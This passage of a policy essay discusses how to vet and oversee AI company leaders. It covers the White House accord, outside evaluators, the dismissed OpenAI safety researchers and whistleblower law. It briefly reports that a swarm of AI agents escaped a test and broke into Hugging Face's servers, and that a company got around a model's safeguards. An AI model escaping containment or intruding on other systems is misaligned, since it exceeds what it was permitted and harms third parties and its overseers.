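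On these numbers, oversight reduces risk more than vetting does, as Freese would expect. However, an untrustworthy leader will also try to weaken oversight. If this raised its failure rate from 30% to 50%, the risk without vetting would be 5% instead of 3%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well oversight can withstand a leader's attempts to weaken it.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised more oversight when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports.

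In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They made a softer promise about the board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

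The accord could help directors considerably, because it gives them a source of information other than the chief executive. But its four layers deal with models and controls and include no check on the leaders' honesty. An auditor who confirms that a safeguard works may never ask what the chief executive told the board about it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal law require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to review their governance structures as well as their safety measures. The auditor could check whether the directors on a nominating committee are as independent as the company claims.

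Auditors have their own conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* reports that AI companies have often paid the organisations that evaluate them and hired away their staff. Its author, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, wants companies to fund evaluators through a separate nonprofit and disclose how much they pay them. California passed laws in September 2026 to certify AI evaluators and register auditors. These laws may help with competence, but they do not change who pays the evaluators and auditors.

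President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Investors and founders in San Francisco were delighted, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. The accord is voluntary, but it is still useful for vetting because it sets deadlines. By February 2027, anyone assessing these leaders can see whether they met those deadlines.

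### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI has already let outsiders investigate one of its failures. After a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They also said evaluators could publish findings without the companies' editorial control, apart from limited redactions.

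Such access matters because companies do not always report their own failures promptly. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Its writers support AI whistleblowers and criticise OpenAI's conduct. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

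A vetter needs to compare what a company knew, and when, with what it told the public. An evaluator who can read internal messages could make that comparison. A delay in disclosure may still have an innocent explanation, such as engineers needing time to work out what had happened.

Even limited redactions could hide something damaging, and a company can always say the material was sensitive. A second outside reader, bound to secrecy, could check whether the redactions were justified.

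Evaluators also study systems, so they will seldom learn how a chief executive treats a deputy. Their reports deserve a lot of weight in judging whether a company's public safety statements are accurate, but little in judging a leader's private honesty.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

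The researchers disputed this in an open letter. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

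Koch also reports the researchers' accounts. Wang said that a technical error by OpenAI led her to open an executive's email by accident, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it could also punish critics by calling their criticism a leak. The messages the three sent to METR and others, and the rules in force at the time, would probably settle much of the argument. OpenAI could let an independent investigator read both without publishing any secrets.

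Whatever the truth, other employees may now be more cautious about speaking to evaluators, as the researchers said they feared. That would make vetting harder, because the people who know most about a leader's conduct would have another reason to stay silent.

American law gives these employees patchy protection. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal. California's SB 53 goes further, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects safety warnings only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees it covers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

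A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This would be an improvement, but an employee who discovered that the chief executive had misled directors about a personal investment might still have no protection, because nobody's safety would be at stake.

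Without waiting for Congress, a board can give staff a way to reach an independent director that bypasses management, and promise that no manager can dismiss someone who has used it until that director has reviewed the case. This recommendation is based on an analogy with ordinary fraud, which employees' tips often expose. Nobody has shown that such a channel works when the report is about the founder.

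### Who should do the vetting

Boards are the obvious choice to do the vetting because they make most of the appointments and can demand internal documents, but they are also the easiest to capture. Directors who owe their seats to a chief executive, or who fear losing the company's staff, have reasons not to look closely. A board can reduce this problem by letting its independent members choose an outside investigator, who gives all of them the full report at the same time.

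An industry body could keep records that no single board has. Nguyen suggests that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation for AI that could set and enforce standards. FINRA has a similar role in finance. An AI body could likewise record proven misconduct and collect statements from former employers, similar to the regulatory references that British banks must obtain.

The body's members would also be competitors, and they might use its rules to keep out a rival. Subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' calls to slow development broke antitrust law. An agreement about who may run an AI company could provoke a similar suit.

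A regulator can compel people to answer and does not depend on the companies for money, but its power could be abused for political ends. The dispute over the government's power to hold back AI models is a warning of that danger. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that the order did not follow any systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton asks whether OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, would have been treated the same way, or whether officials were already inclined to punish Anthropic after it fell out with the Pentagon.

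Sexton proposes replacing such improvised decisions with a mandatory process that treats every company alike. Senators were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI prefers a federal evaluator that can recommend safeguards but cannot stop a release.

A power to disqualify people would be easier to abuse than a power to block models. Engineers can repeat a test of a model, but "bad character" can mean almost anything, and state bars have used such vague standards to exclude people for their politics. A government could also threaten a critic with a review without ever starting one.

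A regulator's power over appointments should therefore be narrow. It could disqualify someone for specific conduct it has proved, such as falsifying safety results or lying to investigators, and it should publish its reasons. Judgments about a person's general trustworthiness are better left to the board.

Courts are the best at testing disputed accounts, because witnesses testify under oath and each side can demand documents. But courts are too slow and expensive to examine every nominee, and a case may end without answering the vetter's question, as Musk v. Altman did. They are better suited to hearing appeals from people a regulator has disqualified. This division of labour rests on analogy with finance and law, since no country appears to have tried it with AI companies.

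Any of these bodies would collect sensitive information about people who may have done nothing wrong. It should ask only about matters that bear on the post, limit who can read the file, and destroy most of it after a fixed period. It should not ask about health or family life unless they create a specific conflict of interest. A vetter who demands too much will lose good candidates, particularly for a part-time seat on a safety committee.

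Vetting can also exclude the people a safety committee most needs, because someone who once challenged an employer may have a dismissal on their record and several former managers who dislike them. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired would have to explain an alleged breach of trust to any future vetter, even if their account is correct.

Vetters should not ignore dismissals, because past dismissals helped to predict later ones among police officers. But they can find out what the dispute behind a dismissal was about, read what each side wrote at the time, and check whether later events supported the candidate's objection. If the candidate was right and lost the job for objecting, the dismissal should count in their favour.
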